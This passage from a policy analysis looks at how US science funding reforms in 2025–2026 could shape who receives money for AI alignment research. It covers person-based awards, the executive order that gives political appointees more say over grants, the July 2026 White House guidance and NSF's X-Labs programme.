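Some funders choose a researcher and let them decide what to study. The best-known evidence for this approach is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied mostly on ordinary NIH grants. The institute appointed its investigators for five years at a time, reviewed them leniently at the first renewal and gave those it dropped two more years of funding.

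The investigators published 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%, after adjusting for their earlier records. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier paper. Both increases would be expected if they were taking more risks. The prestige of the appointment probably explains little of the difference, since it had only a small effect on citations to their earlier papers.

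But the institute chose people who were already rising stars, and its committees may have seen promise that doesn't show in a publication record. The investigators may also have had more money. So the study supports giving excellent scientists more freedom, but not the claim that a funder can find overlooked scientists this way. A committee with no project to judge has only the person's record and reputation to go on. When the NIH launched its own version, the Director's Pioneer Award, in 2004, all nine winners were men. In 2005, after the NIH changed the call for applications and the selection process, six of the 13 winners were women.

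Canada already funds AI researchers in this way, and at least three of its four leads in the Alignment Project hold CIFAR chairs. An award to a person can give them an advantage when they next compete for project funding.

A fellowship for doctoral students or new researchers would be different, because few of them are eminent yet. It would help most if recipients could take it to another university. An Alignment Project grant ends when its holder changes university, whereas NSF's graduate fellowships move with the student. But students with portable awards may well choose Stanford or MIT, so these awards could spread money among more people and still leave it at the same universities.

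### "Repeat players" and political appointees

President Trump's August 2025 executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025), directs US agencies to choose a broad range of grant recipients over "a select group of repeat players". If agencies consider an applicant's institution at all, they should give more weight to its rigour than to its prestige. They should write calls for proposals in plain language, so that applicants need less legal and technical help. Other things being equal, they should favour institutions with lower overhead rates.

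The order does not define a repeat player or set a limit on awards. If agencies count universities, almost every research university is a repeat player, but if they count people, a Stanford physicist who applies for a first alignment grant is not. A safety non-profit with tens of millions of dollars from foundations but no federal grants would be a newcomer. The order also covers only grants and similar assistance, so it may not apply to AI Forge, which pays universities through subcontracts.

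The same order gives political appointees more control over who receives grants. A senior appointee at each agency must approve calls for proposals, and the agency must discuss awards with an appointee or the appointee's deputy before making them. Appointees must use their own judgement and may not routinely defer to peer reviewers, whose recommendations remain advisory. Awards must also advance the president's priorities where relevant, and agencies should be able to end a grant that no longer fits them.

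In 2026, the White House budget office proposed regulations that go further. They would let appointees, rather than peer reviewers, choose which proposals to fund, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The regulations were still a proposal in late July.

Kratsios defends political direction by arguing that voters elect the government, so it should decide how to spend public money, while scientists decide how to do the research. He also argues that peer review protects incumbents, because people who receive grants often judge other people's proposals, and that panels let officials avoid blame for timid choices. Kovac reports that he told Congress that fewer applicants were proposing groundbreaking ideas and that NSF's awards would still depend on merit.

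Many scientists disagree. The leaders of the American Physical Society warned in a letter that the proposed rule would "let political preference override expert peer review" and limit collaboration (APS News, 2026). Seger (2025), in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, described the earlier order as an attempt to subvert peer review. Federal grant staff also had concerns about that order, including extra bureaucracy (Government Executive, 2025).

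Research on peer review partly supports both sides. Reviewers have biases, but ARPA-E's directors chose no better than reviewers did, and the NIH's fellowship staff chose worse. Neither the directors nor the staff were political appointees, who answer to an elected president but may know little about the research. An appointee could use this power to turn away a university that always wins, or to help one with good connections in Washington. The order's preference for new recipients may matter less than who the appointees are.

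### The July 2026 guidance

The White House science office set out a plan for spreading money more widely in July 2026. McKenzie (2026), in *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*, summarises it as funding researchers with big ideas instead of elite universities. Kratsios calls the current system an "incumbency tax" on young scientists, and notes that the average age of scientists leading NIH grants rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008.

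In a memo attached to the report, Kratsios and the budget director, Russell Vought, turn these ideas into guidance for agencies. They say agencies should offer more fellowships that students and young researchers can take anywhere, more grants of five years or longer for the best researchers, and small "fast grants" with decisions in under a month. Agencies should also consider golden tickets and give programme officers more discretion. Those with research budgets of $3 billion or more had 90 days to submit a plan.

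The fast grants look most useful to newcomers in alignment, because someone with a few pages and a small experiment could get started without a long record. But officials who decide quickly may also be tempted to rely on names they know. The longer grants would probably go to people who are already eminent, for the same reasons that the Howard Hughes appointments do.

One part of the memo could help incumbents. Under it, agencies should favour projects that bring in money from companies, philanthropists or other outside sources, and should use those funders' networks to find good grants. In alignment, this would help groups that Coefficient Giving already supports and universities with AI companies as partners. An unknown researcher with no donor would find it harder to compete, even though the policy is supposed to put individuals first.

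According to Kovac, Kratsios told Congress that federal research funding would fall in 2027. A cut would make it harder for agencies to add new recipients without taking money from existing ones.

NSF responded to the report in October 2026 with plans for an Office of Metascience, which will test new ways of reviewing and funding research and publish the results. Its tests could fill some gaps in the evidence on hidden names, golden tickets and lotteries, but probably not before the next few rounds of AI Forge.

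### X-Labs and independent teams

X-Labs is NSF's largest attempt to fund research outside traditional institutions. *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, the proposal from the think tank rebuilding.tech that gave the programme its name, called for 20 independent laboratories with $10 million to $50 million a year each. In May 2026, NSF announced $1.5 billion over ten years, an average of $150 million a year. That would fund only three laboratories at the programme's maximum of $50 million a year each. X-Labs may therefore fund new kinds of organisation but concentrate the money in very few of them.

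Any responsible American organisation can apply, according to NSF's call for proposals. A team first gets up to $1.5 million for nine to 12 months of preparation. To qualify for the larger awards, which initially last two to three years, the team must control its own budget, hiring, research direction and intellectual property, and it can't share a board with a parent institution. A university can host a team during preparation, but the team must then become largely independent of it.

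A safety non-profit such as Redwood Research already has its own board and staff, so it would pass this test much more easily than a university laboratory. The money would also be enough to interest Redwood, whose $70 million over two years comes to $35 million a year, less than the X-Labs maximum. The programme would thus shift funding away from universities, but quite possibly towards organisations that are already well established thanks to private donors.

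Other rules might count against those organisations. Applicants must explain why existing institutions and funders are not meeting the need, which is harder for a group with a large foundation grant. NSF also rules out technologies that already attract substantial investment from companies or venture capital, and its reviewers could easily put much research on large AI models in that category.

Like the British funds, NSF pays in arrears, usually once a quarter and after a team completes a milestone. A team that spends $1.5 million evenly over a year could need $375,000 before its first payment. The terms are also unusually open to negotiation. R&D World reported that NSF answered most questions about eligibility and selection at its public webinars with some version of "it depends", which favours applicants who know how to deal with the agency.

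None of this money is currently for alignment. NSF's five topics are scientific instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, the function of proteins and genomes, and energy-efficient computing. AI for physical systems is the closest to alignment, but the University of Colorado Boulder's summary of it lists examples such as robot swarms, new sensors and AI that works offline, with none about safety. A team could still propose a way to keep robots under human control, but would have to present it as a new technology platform.

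In December 2026, NSF announced that it intended to fund seven teams on the first topic, scientific instruments. One is at MIT, and another is at Convergent Research, a non-profit founded in 2021 with philanthropic money to set up research organisations of this kind. NSF asked for ideas for further topics in September, so it could still add one on AI safety. If it does, the choice of host will matter, because a team that starts at MIT can draw on the university's name and staff when it applies, even if it must leave later.
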